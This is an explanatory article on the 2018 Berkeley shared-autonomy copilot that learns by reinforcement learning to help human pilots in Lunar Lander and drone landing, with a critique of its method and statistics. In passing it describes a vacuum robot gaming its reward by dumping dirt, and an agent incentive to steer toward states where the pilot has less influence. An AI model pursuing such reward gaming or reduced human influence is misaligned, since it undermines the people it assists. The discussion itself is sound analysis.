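# The 2018 BAIR Blog post on shared autonomy via deep reinforcement learning

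## Helping a person whose goal is hidden: the problem before 2018

In 2018 Siddharth Reddy, Anca Dragan and Sergey Levine, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, presented a software copilot for people who steer machines by hand. They described it in a paper, *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, and in a post on the blog of the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research (BAIR) lab. Their central claim is that a copilot can learn, by trial and reward, to help a human pilot without being told the pilot's goal. Pilot and copilot together then do the task better than either does alone. The technical details here come from the paper and from Reddy's dissertation, *Building Assistive Sensorimotor Interfaces through Human-in-the-Loop Machine Learning* (2022), whose fourth chapter reproduces the paper.

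In shared autonomy, a person and an automated system control one machine together in pursuit of the person's goal. For example, a pilot landing a quadrotor, a small drone with four rotors, knows where it should come down but has to manage several directions of movement at once on an aircraft that responds in unfamiliar ways. A computer can hold the drone steady and set it down gently, but it cannot tell from its sensors which spot the pilot has in mind, particularly if the choice depends on what the pilot means to do after landing. Its only clue is the pilot's poor handling of the controls.

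People have long shared control with machines in this way. Reddy traces the idea to a remote manipulator produced in 1949 by Ray Goertz, who worked on equipment for handling radioactive materials. More than sixty years later, the operator was still a weak point. In 2015 DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, held the finals of a contest in which remotely operated robots drove a car, drilled and climbed stairs at a simulated disaster site. *What Happened at the DARPA Robotics Challenge, and Why?*, by Atkeson, Babu and colleagues, collects the teams' own accounts. Each of the top six teams had made major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task. Atkeson and colleagues entered the contest thinking the robots were the problem but came to think the operators were, although they also credited the operators with most of what went well. These accounts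 are voluntary, and a team may find it easier to blame a hurried operator than its own engineering, but the same teams also reported software bugs and broken hardware.

### Guess the goal, then help

The obvious way to help is to guess what the person wants and assist with it. Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, surveyed the systems that do this. Some take over completely once a prediction passes a confidence threshold. Others compute the command a fully automatic controller would give for the most likely goal, then blend it with the user's command in a proportion that depends on confidence. Blending takes little computation and often works, but these systems don't check the blended command itself. If the user steers left around a tree and the controller steers right, either command alone would avoid the tree,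 but their average steers into it.

Waiting for confidence also leaves the person without help for much of the task. In an experiment where people used a robot arm to pick up a bite from a plate, a guess-first system assisted for only 31% of the time on average, and 29.4 seconds passed before it first reached its confidence threshold. Much of the useful work in that task, such as turning the fork the right way and bringing it near the plate, is the same whichever bite the person wants.

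Using that observation requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the study of how a program can learn to act from rewards. A *state* describes the world at one moment, such as a drone's position, speed and tilt. An *action* is something the controller can do next, and the *dynamics* are the rule for how actions change the state. A *reward* is a number that scores each step, perhaps a large positive one for a safe landing and a large negative one for a crash. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The aim is to find a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The *Q-value* of an action in a state is the total future reward expected after taking it. A controller with accurate Q-values can choose the action with the highest one without planning further ahead.

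All this assumes the controller can observe the whole state. If it cannot, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), and the controller has to act on a *belief*, which is a probability for each possible value of the hidden part.

### The goal as a hidden part of the state

*Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015) treated the person's goal as the hidden part of the state. The state is a pair (x, g), where x is the robot's physical state, which the system can observe, and g is one goal from a finite set. The goal stays fixed while the robot moves. A *user policy*, p(u | x, g), gives the probability of each user input u in each state for each goal. The system observes the inputs and uses Bayes' rule to update its belief about the goal: the probability of a goal is proportional to its prior probability multiplied by the probability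 of every input so far, given that goal.

Suppose a drone hovers between two landing pads, and the copilot starts with a probability of 0.5 for each. The user policy says that a pilot bound for the left pad pushes the stick left 80% of the time, and that a pilot bound for the right pad does so 30% of the time, through clumsiness or to correct a wobble. The pilot pushes left. The new probability of the left pad is

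(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 0.40 / 0.55 ≈ 0.73.

A second push to the left raises it to 0.64 / 0.73, or about 0.88.

The system must now choose an action. Solving a POMDP exactly is generally intractable, so Javdani and colleagues used an approximation called hindsight optimization. For each goal, it works out how much an action would cost in the long run if that goal were certain, and then averages these costs, weighting each by the probability of its goal. (Their paper works with costs to keep low, which are rewards with the sign reversed.) Here are some invented costs, in seconds until landing, for the two pads:

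| Next move | Cost if left pad | Cost if right pad | Expected cost after one push | Expected cost after two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly left | 10 | 14 | 11.1 | 10.5 |
| Fly straight ahead | 11 | 11 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Fly right | 14 | 10 | 12.9 | 13.5 |

After one push, the best move is straight ahead, which brings the drone closer to both pads. After two, the best move is left. The copilot can help without first settling on a single goal, which is the advantage over guessing first. The approximation is limited because it values actions as though the goal were about to become known, so the copilot never acts to find out what the goal is. Javdani and colleagues thought this suited the setting, because the person provides input continuously anyway and would probably dislike being probed.

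They also added a penalty for departing from the user's command, because earlier studies suggested that people like to stay in control. To infer the goal, they used only the user's inputs and not the robot's own movement. Otherwise, if the robot moved towards a cup on weak evidence, that movement would count as further evidence that the person wanted the cup.

Ten people with experience in robotics tried the system, using joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block or a cup. They finished faster than with a blending system (p = 0.006) and gave less input (p = 0.021). On a preference scale from 1 (blending) to 7 (the new method), however, they averaged 2.9, which leans towards blending but was not statistically significant in so small a group. One participant complained that the robot seemed to have a mind of its own. In the longer 2017 study, Javdani and colleagues found no clear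 preference for simple grasping, and a preference for the POMDP method in the harder feeding task. People may put up with a loss of control when the job is tedious enough. Both studies are consistent with this guess, but neither tested it.

### What the system has to know beforehand

In the pad example, someone had to give the copilot the flight times, the list of pads and the figures of 80% and 30%. These correspond to three things that, according to Reddy and colleagues, earlier methods tended to assume were known: the dynamics, the goal space (the set of goals the pilot might have) and the user policy. They argue that each assumption can fail.

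Their objection to assuming known dynamics is that an accurate model of how a machine behaves in every condition can be harder to obtain than the skill of doing the task. A fixed goal space is also a problem because people often want things they could not list in advance but would recognize at once. The graspable objects on a table are easy to list, but a drone pilot could not list every landing place that would look right in the camera image, even though the pilot can quickly tell whether the drone has reached one.

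The user policy needs the most care of the three, because a wrong one can do active harm. Methods of this kind usually model people as nearly optimal with some random error. Random errors average out as inputs accumulate, but systematic errors do not. For example, a pilot heading for the right-hand pad might wrongly believe that the drone is drifting to the right and keep tapping left to compensate. Under the user policy above, two taps put 88% probability on the wrong pad, and every further tap raises that probability. Reddy gives evidence of such biases from another study in the dissertation, in which twelve people played Lunar Lander, a video game about landing a spacecraft, and appeared to play as though gravity were weaker than it was. Reddy adds that cognitive scientists are still cataloguing human biases, so nobody can write down one user policy that covers them all.

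Javdani and colleagues expected designers to learn the user policy from demonstrations, so a "known" policy need not be written by hand. But they also assumed that people give their inputs as if no assistance existed, and their own study cast doubt on this. Some participants who liked the system changed how they steered, letting the robot do most of the work and nudging it only to indicate the right object.

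One line of research avoids guessing the goal. In minimal intervention, the system passes the user's command through and changes it only as much as safety requires. A car built on this principle lets the driver steer freely until the steering would take it off the road, then applies the smallest correction that keeps it on. The driver keeps nearly all the control, and the system does not need to know the destination. However, Reddy and colleagues point out that parallel autonomy, a version developed for driving, requires the location of the road's edges and a model of how other cars behave, while a related method called outer-loop stabilization requires the user's goal. The help is also narrower, since keeping a drone from crashing does not get it to the pad. The 2018 copilot still borrows the principle, choosing from the actions it rates as good enough the one closest to the pilot's command.

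### Assistance as a game for two

Alongside this work on robots, Fern, Natarajan and colleagues developed a more general account of helping. Their 2014 paper, *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, defined a hidden-goal Markov decision process, in which a person and an assistant take turns to act. The assistant sees everything except the person's goal, and both are scored by the same reward. The person follows a fixed policy, which need not be a good one. The paper's examples were household and office tasks, such as finding a folder with the help of a program that offers shortcuts. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best assistance is PSPACE-complete, even when every action has a predictable effect. Problems in this class are widely thought to have no efficient general solution. The proof relies on unusual cases in which the person's behaviour reveals practically nothing about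 the goal until it is too late to help.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player. Their game, from a Berkeley group that included Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell, consists of

- a set S of world states;
- a set of actions for the human, Aᴴ, and another for the robot, Aᴿ;
- dynamics T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ), the probability of each next state given both actions;
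- a set Θ of reward parameters, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) that both players share;
- a distribution P₀(s, θ) over starting states and parameters;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which sets how much later rewards count.

The game starts with a random state and a random value of θ, and only the human sees θ. At every step, both players observe the state, choose their actions, see each other's actions and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies, one for each player, that maximizes the expected sum of discounted rewards. In the drone example, θ would represent the correct pad.

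This problem is now called an assistance game. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) credit both of these papers with introducing it under different names, and count the 2015 robot-arm system among the small early cases. The connection is close because, when the human's policy is held fixed, the robot's problem becomes a POMDP with a hidden goal.

Treating the human as a player matters because the human can then act to teach the robot. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a human and a robot make office supplies. A paperclip is worth θ to the human and a staple 1 − θ. The human first makes two items in any combination, then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.52, a very slight preference for paperclips, and the robot starts by treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. A human who ignores the robot makes two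 paperclips, worth 1.04. The robot can infer only that θ is above one half, so it makes 90 paperclips, worth 46.8. If the human instead makes one of each, and the robot reads this as near-indifference, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human gives up 0.04 on the first two items and gains 3.2 on the robot's. Standard methods for inferring rewards from behaviour don't allow for such a signal, because they assume that people always act efficiently on their own account.

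The Berkeley group offered the assistance game as a formal definition of value alignment, the problem of getting an autonomous system to pursue what people actually want. People misstate their objectives. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it cleans up does best by dumping the dirt and cleaning it up again. In an assistance game, the robot is instead scored on the human's real reward, which it does not know, so it can improve its expected score by learning from the person. This uncertainty gives it an incentive to watch the person, and to ask questions where possible, without the designers adding a separate rule.

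The best pair of policies depends on the human and robot being able to agree on their conventions beforehand. In the office-supplies game, a robot that misread the even split would lose the benefit. The game was also hard to compute. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that it can be solved as a POMDP in which the robot tracks only the state and its belief about θ, but the number of actions in that POMDP grows exponentially with the number of possible values of θ. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removed this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information, and also relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. Dragan co-wrote both that paper and the 2016 one. The copilot she built with Reddy and Levine started from the robotics side of the problem, and its learning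 algorithm treats the pilot as part of the environment.

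## The 2018 method: learning to correct the pilot without a model of the goal

The copilot gets information about the goal from only two sources, the pilot's commands throughout the flight and a reward at the end based on how the flight went.

### A reward in two parts

Reddy and colleagues write the reward for each step as a sum:

R(s, a, s′) = R_general(s, a, s′) + R_feedback(s, a, s′),

where s is the state before action a and s′ is the state after it. The designers write the general term themselves, and it covers whatever is good or bad for any pilot. In Lunar Lander it penalizes speed and tilt, and for the drone it penalizes distance from the landing pad. The feedback term depends on what the pilot wants, so the designers cannot write it down. The copilot only has to receive its value, which might come from a pilot pressing a button once per flight to report success or failure.

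In practice the two terms differ mainly in timing. A Lunar Lander flight can last 1,000 steps, and the feedback comes only at the end, as a large positive number for landing at the intended site or a large negative one for crashing or flying out of bounds. With that number alone, the copilot would have to work out which steps had mattered. The general term gives it something to learn from at every step, but on its own would teach it only to land gently, not to land at a particular site.

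The copilot gets some information about the goal during training, because the final reward depends on whether the flight ended in the right place, which somebody has to judge. It never receives the goal itself, as coordinates or a label, and on a new flight it has only the pilot's commands to indicate the goal. In much of the earlier work on learning from human feedback, people trained an agent that then worked alone. This copilot still needs its pilot after training, because each flight may have a different goal.

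### What the network receives

The copilot's network estimates Q-values from a combined observation,

s̃ₜ = [sₜ, uₜ],

which is the sensor readings at time t with some information from the user, uₜ, appended. In the simplest version, uₜ is the pilot's current command. The network treats it like a reading from one more sensor. For Lunar Lander, the network takes in eight numbers describing the craft's position, motion, tilt and ground contact, along with the command, and puts out a Q-value for each of six possible actions. It is small by current standards, with two hidden layers of 64 units.

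Suppose a drone hovers midway between two pads, and over many training flights the copilot sometimes tries flying left. Those flights often end with the reward for a correct landing if the pilot was also pushing left, but seldom if the pilot was pushing right. As the network fits these outcomes, its Q-value for flying left comes to depend on the position of the stick. The network has no variable for "the left pad" and no built-in rule that pushing left means wanting to go left. It could therefore learn to interpret the inputs of a pilot who habitually taps left while heading right, as long as that pilot steers differently when the left pad is the goal.

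Sometimes the designers do know more, so Reddy and colleagues define three settings. The dynamics are unknown in all of them.

| Setting | What the designers know | What the network receives from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Known user policy | The possible goals, and how a pilot steers for each | The most probable goal, by Bayes' rule |
| Known goal space | The possible goals only | A goal predicted by a second network |
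| Minimal assumptions | Neither | The pilot's current command |

When the user's policy is known, the copilot infers the goal much as the 2015 robot-arm system did. The user model comes from maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes that people more often choose actions with higher Q-values for their goal. The Q-values come from a separate round of training. When only the set of possible goals is known, the designers collect flights from the user and train a recurrent network to predict the goal from all the states and commands so far. Listing the goals also simplifies the feedback to a high reward for reaching the goal and zero otherwise, so the user doesn't have to press a button.

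Both settings give the network a single best guess with no measure of its certainty. In the earlier pad example, the 2015 method responded to a single push to the left by flying straight ahead, which served both pads. The 2018 network would receive "left pad", just as it would after twenty pushes. Some of its training flights will have included wrong guesses, so it can learn some caution on average. But it cannot tell an early, uncertain guess from a late, confident one, except where the drone's position gives a hint.

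### A copilot without memory

Under minimal assumptions, which Reddy and colleagues used for most of their experiments, the copilot receives the pilot's current command but no earlier ones, so evidence about the goal does not accumulate. A second push to the left looks the same as the first, except for any effect the first has had on the drone's position and speed.

Reddy and colleagues noted that past commands also carry information about intent, and that a recurrent network could use them, but they found a copilot without memory more effective for their tasks. They also wrote that inferring intent will in general require memory, and suggested either feeding the network several previous frames or giving it recurrent connections. These remarks are compatible because a pilot who steers continuously keeps giving the copilot new evidence of the goal. If the pilot signaled the goal once and then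 let go of the stick, a copilot without memory would have no evidence to use.

A later copilot gives a rough idea of how much memory can help. In *Reinforcement Learning for Shared Autonomy Drone Landings*, Backman and colleagues (2022) trained a copilot to help land a drone on one of several platforms, with and without a recurrent component. In simulation, the average landing error was 5.3 centimetres with the component and 6.2 without it, compared with 36.2 for the simulated pilot alone. The gain from memory was small, although even the version without the recurrent component received some information about the previous state. The error rose more, to 10.9 centimetres, when the part of the learner that scores actions was trained without access to the true goal.

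### Choosing an action close to the command

The copilot does not simply take the action with the highest Q-value. It first subtracts the lowest Q-value in the current state from all of them:

Q′(s̃, a) = Q(s̃, a) − min over a′ of Q(s̃, a′).

The worst action now scores zero. The copilot then keeps every action that satisfies

Q′(s̃, a) ≥ (1 − α) Q′(s̃, a*),

where a* is the best action and α is the pilot tolerance, a number from 0 to 1. From the actions that remain, it executes the one most similar to the pilot's command. Similarity is the number of controls on which two actions agree. A Lunar Lander action has two parts, steering (left, right or none) and the main engine (on or off), so the similarity can be 0, 1 or 2.

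Suppose the lander is falling too fast. The pilot wants to go left but has forgotten the engine, so the command is (left, off). Here are some invented Q-values, already shifted, with α set to 0.6. The best action scores 10, so the threshold is 0.4 × 10 = 4.

| Action | Shifted Q-value | At least 4? | Agreement with (left, off) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | 10 | Yes | 0 |
| Left, on | 8 | Yes | 1 |
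| Right, on | 7 | Yes | 0 |
| No steering, off | 3 | No | 1 |
| Left, off | 2 | No | 2 |
| Right, off | 0 | No | 1 |

The copilot executes (left, on). It fires the engine, which the pilot did not do, but keeps the pilot's steering, even though flying without steering has a higher value. At α = 0 the threshold rises to 10, and the copilot takes the best action whatever the pilot commands. The command still has some influence because it is an input to the network that computes the Q-values. At α = 1 the threshold is zero and every action passes, so the copilot always executes the pilot's command.

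In this example, the pilot's own command passes once α reaches 0.8. At α = 0.75, the threshold is 2.5, and two actions tie as the most similar to the pilot's command: (left, on), worth 8, and (no steering, off), worth 3. The formula doesn't specify how to break the tie. Choosing the action with the higher Q-value would be sensible, since the other action means continuing to fall with the engine off.

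The subtraction is needed because Q-values are often negative. The shifted values above could have come from raw values of −20, −22, −23, −27, −28 and −30. Without the subtraction, the threshold at α = 0.6 would be 0.4 × (−20) = −8, and not even the best action would reach it. Because of the subtraction, multiplying all the Q-values by a positive number or adding a constant to them also does not change the copilot's choice.

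This insensitivity to scale can also lead the copilot to override commands needlessly. Raw values of 100, 99.8, 99.7, 99.3, 99.2 and 99 are spaced in the same proportions as those in the table, so the copilot would override the same command, although obeying it would reduce the expected reward by less than 1%. The test compares actions only with the gap between the best and worst in that state. It can also be too lenient, because one disastrous action makes the gap so wide that merely bad actions pass.

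An alternative is to measure the loss directly, as in a 2020 method by Bragg and Brunskill that *Proximal State Nudging* (Srivastava, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) used as a baseline alongside the 2018 copilot. The method can replace the person's action with an expert's when the two actions' Q-values differ by more than a fixed threshold, and is more likely to do so when the difference is larger. Such a rule can leave trivial errors uncorrected, but somebody has to choose the threshold in units of reward, which vary from task to task.

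### Why the pilot needs to feel in control

Even though the network takes the pilot's command as input, there are reasons for the copilot not to always choose the action with the highest Q-value. One is that Q-values are estimates, and some pilots already fly nearly as well as possible. Reddy and colleagues put more weight on how overriding pilots affects their commands. People steer by watching what their last movement did and adjusting the next one. If the machine repeatedly does something else, they lose that feedback, and their commands, which are the copilot's only source of information about the goal, become a poorer guide to what they want.

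For evidence, Reddy and colleagues cite *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations* (Laskey, Chuck and colleagues, 2016), in which ten people taught a robot to separate one object from a cluster. They taught it in two ways, by driving it themselves or by watching its attempts and marking the correction they would have made at each moment, without seeing what the correction would do. After 60 attempts, robots taught by driving succeeded 60% of the time and robots taught by correction 40%. The corrections could be highly inconsistent. The study supports the copilot's design only indirectly, because nobody in it was steering a vehicle that sometimes did not follow their commands. The robot's own attempts also led it into awkward positions that were harder to learn from, which may account for part of the gap.

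Srivastava and colleagues raise a related concern about people who are still learning to steer. Learners can connect an outcome with their own action only when assistance is low, so after a helpful correction they may believe their mistake worked. The system therefore reduces its assistance in situations where it estimates the person has most to learn.

The pilot tolerance is a crude way to balance these needs. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, object that designers have to tune α by hand, and that its value doesn't directly control how often the copilot intervenes. They also point out that the similarity function depends on the task. Counting matching controls, for example, treats "right" and "no steering" as equally far from "left", though most pilots would consider "right" further away. On the drone, where an action combines a movement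 with a rotation, turning the wrong way counts the same as not turning.

Tan and colleagues also note that comparing the Q-values of separate actions makes the method difficult to use with continuous controls. A joystick has too many possible positions to score each one. When Backman and colleagues applied the 2018 rule to their drone, they had to reduce the simulated pilot's commands to 27 discrete actions.

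### Training between flights

The copilot uses the same action rule during and after training. At each step, it observes the state and the command, executes the action the rule selects, and receives a reward along with the next state and command. It stores this in a *replay memory*, a record of past experience. When the flight ends, the learning algorithm repeatedly draws small random batches from this memory and adjusts the network. Each moment of flight can therefore contribute to many adjustments, which helps when a person has to supply the flights.

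For each stored step, the algorithm computes a target for the Q-value of the action the copilot took:

y = r + γ Q̂(s̃′, a⁺), where a⁺ is the action with the highest Q(s̃′, a′).

Here r is the reward, γ is the discount factor, s̃′ is the next observation, and Q̂ is an older copy of the network. The algorithm changes the network's weights to reduce the squared difference between y and the network's current estimate. It updates the copy only at intervals, so that the targets do not shift with every adjustment. The main network chooses the next action and the copy estimates that action's value, an arrangement called double Q-learning. If one network did both, it would tend to pick actions whose values it had overestimated by chance, and the targets would include those errors.

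Deep Q-networks, the best-known version of this approach, update their weights after every step. With a person at the controls, the extra computation can make the interface lag, which would disrupt the feedback the pilot depends on. Lunar Lander runs at 50 frames a second, leaving 20 milliseconds per frame. Reddy and colleagues therefore used a variant called neural fitted Q-iteration and updated the weights only between flights.

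The action rule also restricts the choice of learning algorithm. An *on-policy* algorithm learns from actions chosen by the policy it is evaluating. The 2018 copilot often takes an action that resembles the pilot's command instead of the one its network rates highest. An *off-policy* algorithm such as Q-learning can learn from actions chosen in any way, so the designers could decide how to share control without changing how the copilot learns. Reddy and colleagues also chose Q-learning because it tends to need less experience than the main alternatives.

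Learning from scratch would take more flights than most people have patience for. Because the general term of the split reward does not require a person, the copilot can first learn to fly stably in simulation with no pilot, then continue training with a human who supplies information about the goal. For the drone, the simulator treated the aircraft as a single point that followed commands exactly, with no outside forces and perfect sensors. The copilot is "model-free", meaning it never plans with a model of the dynamics, but somebody still had to write a simple model for it to practise in. Later training on the real aircraft gave it a chance to correct for the simulator's errors.

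Backman and colleagues started from Reddy's published code and enlarged the network, but it failed to converge when they trained it in randomly generated environments, so they had to train it only in the arena they used for testing.

### A mismatch between learning and acting

The training target values the next state as if the copilot will take the best action there, but under the action rule the copilot may take a worse one that is closer to the pilot's command.

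The earlier example shows the size of the difference. Suppose the table describes the next state, the raw and shifted values are equal, the current step earns a reward of −1, and γ is 0.99. The target is then −1 + 0.99 × 10 = 8.9. But at α = 0.6 the copilot will execute (left, on), which has a value of 8, so −1 + 0.99 × 8 = 6.92 is more accurate. Even this is too high, because the value of 8 assumes perfect choices from then on.

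In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) analysed this kind of mismatch in general and proved that Q-learning estimates values as if the agent's preferred action always took effect, even when something else changes it. The copilot's Q-values therefore assume that its preferred action will be taken at every later step. This assumption is correct at α = 0 but becomes too optimistic as α increases, particularly where there is little room for error. A low approach to the pad may score well because a perfectly timed engine burst would make it safe, although the copilot will accept a less than perfect burst if the pilot asks for one. The copilot can still reject a command that has become dangerous, because it checks the threshold again at every step, but it cannot allow in advance for the imperfect commands it will accept later.

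One remedy would be to compute the target from the action that the copilot actually executes next. Langlois and Everitt found that the resulting equations do not always have a solution, and that the agent gains an incentive to reach states in which its actions are changed less. In shared autonomy, that could mean steering towards situations where the pilot has less influence. Ordinary Q-learning creates no such incentive, which is an advantage in an assistant. Its targets also do not contain α, so in principle a pilot can change the tolerance without retraining the copilot.

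That holds only if the pilot's behaviour stays the same. The next observation includes the pilot's next command, and people steer differently depending on how often the machine gives way to them. The proofs by Langlois and Everitt assume an environment with fixed rules, but a pilot who adapts to the copilot changes those rules. Reddy and colleagues expected users to adapt, and suggested that modelling the adaptation explicitly could improve training and help establish whether the learning converges.

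## The 2018 experiments: simulated pilots, Lunar Lander and a real drone

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot with simulated pilots, because people can lose patience over many trials. The team then tested it with twelve people playing Lunar Lander and four people flying a real drone.

In Lunar Lander, two flags mark the landing site, which is in a new random position for each flight. The copilot's sensor readings describe the craft but not the flags, so a copilot flying alone can reach the site only by luck. A flight ends when the craft crashes, flies out of bounds or comes to rest on the ground, or after 20 seconds.

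### Simulated pilots

To make the simulated pilots, Reddy and colleagues first trained a near-optimal pilot that was given the position of the landing site. It landed there in 72% of flights and crashed in 3%. They then made two impaired versions of it. The slow pilot repeats its previous action with a probability of 0.85 at each step, so it keeps each choice for nearly seven steps on average, or about 0.13 seconds. The error-prone pilot picks an action at random 30% of the time. They also wrote a signalling pilot to represent a person who only indicates where the site is. It fires the side thruster that pushes the craft towards the site and never uses the main engine. It always crashes when flying alone.

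| Pilot | Success alone | Crashes alone | Success with copilot | Crashes with copilot | Pilot tolerance (α) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (solo copilot) | – | – | 2.6% | 15.6% | 0 |
| Slow | 15% | 75% | 28.7% | 18.6% | 0.8 |
| Error-prone | 15% | 70% | 24% | 16% | 0.5 |
| Signalling | 0% | 100% | 6% | 65% | 0.2 |
| Near-optimal | 72% | 3% | – | – | – |

The slow pilot and its copilot succeeded more often together than either did alone, as Reddy and colleagues had predicted. With the copilot, the slow pilot's crash rate fell by 56 percentage points, but its success rate rose by only 14. More than half of their flights together ended in neither a crash nor a success, for example because the craft landed in the wrong place or ran out of time.

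The error-prone pilot's gain in successes is less certain. The paper describes ten training runs for each team, with results from the last 100 flights of each run. But it reports a standard error of zero for the average rewards of the error-prone and signalling teams, and all four of their percentages are whole numbers, as a single run of 100 flights would produce. If there was only one run, the rise in successes from 15% to 24% could be chance (p ≈ 0.11), though the fall in crashes from 70% to 16% is far too large to be explained that way.

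Each pilot in the table flew with a different tolerance. When Reddy and colleagues varied α systematically, values near 0.5 worked best for the slow and error-prone pilots, and 0 worked best for the signalling pilot. That makes sense because the signalling pilot's commands are terrible actions but contain useful information, which the copilot can still use at α = 0 without having to carry out the commands.

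They also used the slow pilot to test whether it helps to infer the goal explicitly. The copilot that used Bayes' rule did best, followed by the one that predicted the site with a second network and then the one that received only the current command, although the size of these advantages depended on α. Reddy and colleagues concluded that designers should use a model of the user if they have one that is roughly correct. However, the slow pilot was a favourable case for such a model, because the model expects near-optimal commands and the pilot is near-optimal apart from its delays. The test did not include a pilot with a consistent bias.

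### Swapping the pilots

Reddy and colleagues also expected each copilot to become personalized, so that it would work best with the kind of pilot it had trained with. They trained copilots with each kind of pilot, then tried every pairing for 100 flights. These are the success rates:

| Copilot trained with | Flying with no pilot | With signalling pilot | With slow pilot | With error-prone pilot |
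|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pilot | 2% | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Signalling pilot | 18% | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Slow pilot | 0% | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Error-prone pilot | 10% | 10% | 38% | 21% |

The prediction holds for the signalling pilot, which succeeded 46% of the time with its own copilot and at most 10% with any other. It hardly holds for the others. The slow pilot did slightly better with the error-prone pilot's copilot than with its own, though the seven-point gap could be chance with 100 flights. The error-prone pilot did about equally well with any copilot that had trained with a pilot.

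As further evidence, Reddy and colleagues point out that the signalling pilot's copilot helped the other pilots less than it helped the signalling pilot. But some pilots are easier to help than others, and this copilot worked about as well with the slow and error-prone pilots as their own copilots did. It may have learned to fly better because its training pilot did so little of the flying. Even with no pilot, it succeeded 18% of the time, presumably by landing safely and sometimes doing so on the site by chance. The copilot trained alone succeeded 2% of the time, so not knowing the goal cannot fully explain its poor record, and it is a rather weak baseline for the teams.

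The slow pilot did nearly as well with a copilot that had trained alone as with its own copilot. Reddy and colleagues took this as a sign that a copilot can learn useful habits before it works with a person. But the error-prone pilot succeeded only 4% of the time with the same copilot, compared with 15% with no help. Training a copilot alone may therefore be a good start, but not enough for every pilot.

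The signalling pilot's 46% is hard to reconcile with the 6% in the earlier table, since both figures describe it flying with a copilot trained to help it. The 6% comes from flights made while the copilot was still training, with the tolerance α set to 0.2. The paper does not give the tolerance or the exact reward behind the 46%. A tolerance of 0 would have helped, as would the reshaped feedback reward that Reddy and colleagues used to improve this pilot's results when they varied α. But the average success rates in that experiment all stayed below 40%, so the 46% may also reflect one unusually good copilot. This matters because the signalling pilot provides the only clear evidence of personalization. If only its copilot trained with the reshaped reward, part of that copilot's advantage came from the reward and not from practice with the pilot.

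### Twelve people playing Lunar Lander

For the first study with people, Reddy and colleagues recruited eleven men and one woman, with an average age of 24. After 20 practice flights, each person flew 30 times alone and 30 times with the copilot. Some flew alone first and others flew with the copilot first, so that practice would not favour either condition. The copilot had already trained without a pilot, and it trained further on data from each person.

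Reddy, Dragan and Levine note on their project page that people rarely win Lunar Lander on their own, so they made the lander's legs sturdier to let it survive harder landings. They set α to 0.6 for everyone, judging that this suited the game's difficulty and the average player's skill. A player who pressed nothing might want the engines off or might just not be giving a command, so whenever no key was down, they set α to 0 and the copilot took the action it rated highest. Players could ask for no thrust with a separate key, which the copilot treated like any other command, with α at 0.6.

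Players succeeded more often and crashed less often with the copilot. Both differences were statistically significant in a test comparing each person's results with and without it (F(1, 11) = 165.0 for successes and 260.0 for crashes, p < 0.0001 for both). Players descended smoothly with the copilot, whereas alone they flew winding paths with sudden drops and late corrections. The paper shows success and crash rates only as points on a plot, so the size of the improvement can only be estimated.

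With the copilot, every player also reached the site more often than the copilot did alone, but crashed more often too (p < 0.01 for each person on both measures). The claim that the team does better than either member alone therefore holds for successes but not for crashes. The extra crashes probably occur because the copilot accepts imperfect commands at α = 0.6, which lets through the pilot's mistakes along with their knowledge of the goal. This tradeoff is worthwhile in a game, because a lander that never reaches the flags is useless. With an expensive aircraft, it would depend on how much worse a crash is than a missed landing.

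The study does not show whether adapting the copilot to each person mattered. Every participant's copilot had extra training on that person's data, so the benefit could have come mostly from what the copilot had learned beforehand.

Reddy's dissertation reports how the players rated statements about the copilot from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). They preferred playing with the copilot (an average of 6.17), and all twelve agreed that it helped them avoid crashing. They were less sure that it helped them land between the flags (4.83) or land in time (3.92). Seven agreed that it was too aggressive and gave them too little control, while four disagreed, for an average of 4.67. Some of this dissatisfaction probably reflects how the copilot steadied the craft, which slowed the descent. The players were also comparing the copilot with no help in a game that people usually lose, whereas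 participants in the 2015 robot-arm study compared two kinds of help.

Players were divided on whether they could anticipate the copilot's behaviour. Five agreed, five disagreed and two were neutral. The dissertation marks the average of 4.17 as significantly different from the neutral answer of 4, but repeating the test on the counts gives p ≈ 0.64. Several other p-values in the questionnaire tables also don't match the answers, so the averages and counts are more reliable. All twelve players agreed or strongly agreed that they played differently with the copilot, which supports the expectation that people would adapt to it.

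### Four people flying a drone

The drone task was to land a small quadrotor on a square pad with its camera facing a chosen object, as someone might do to set up a temporary security camera. At the start of each flight, the experimenters named one of four targets: a red chair, a gray chair, some white styrofoam boards or a door. The pilot had 30 seconds and could see only the view from the drone's camera, which made it easy to point the camera but hard to find the pad.

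By contrast, the copilot received the drone's position and its distance to the pad from a motion-capture system in the room, but had no information about which object the pilot wanted to film. The only hidden part of the goal was therefore a direction. This was a narrower test than the landing problem that motivated the work, in which the copilot is not given the pilot's intended landing spot.

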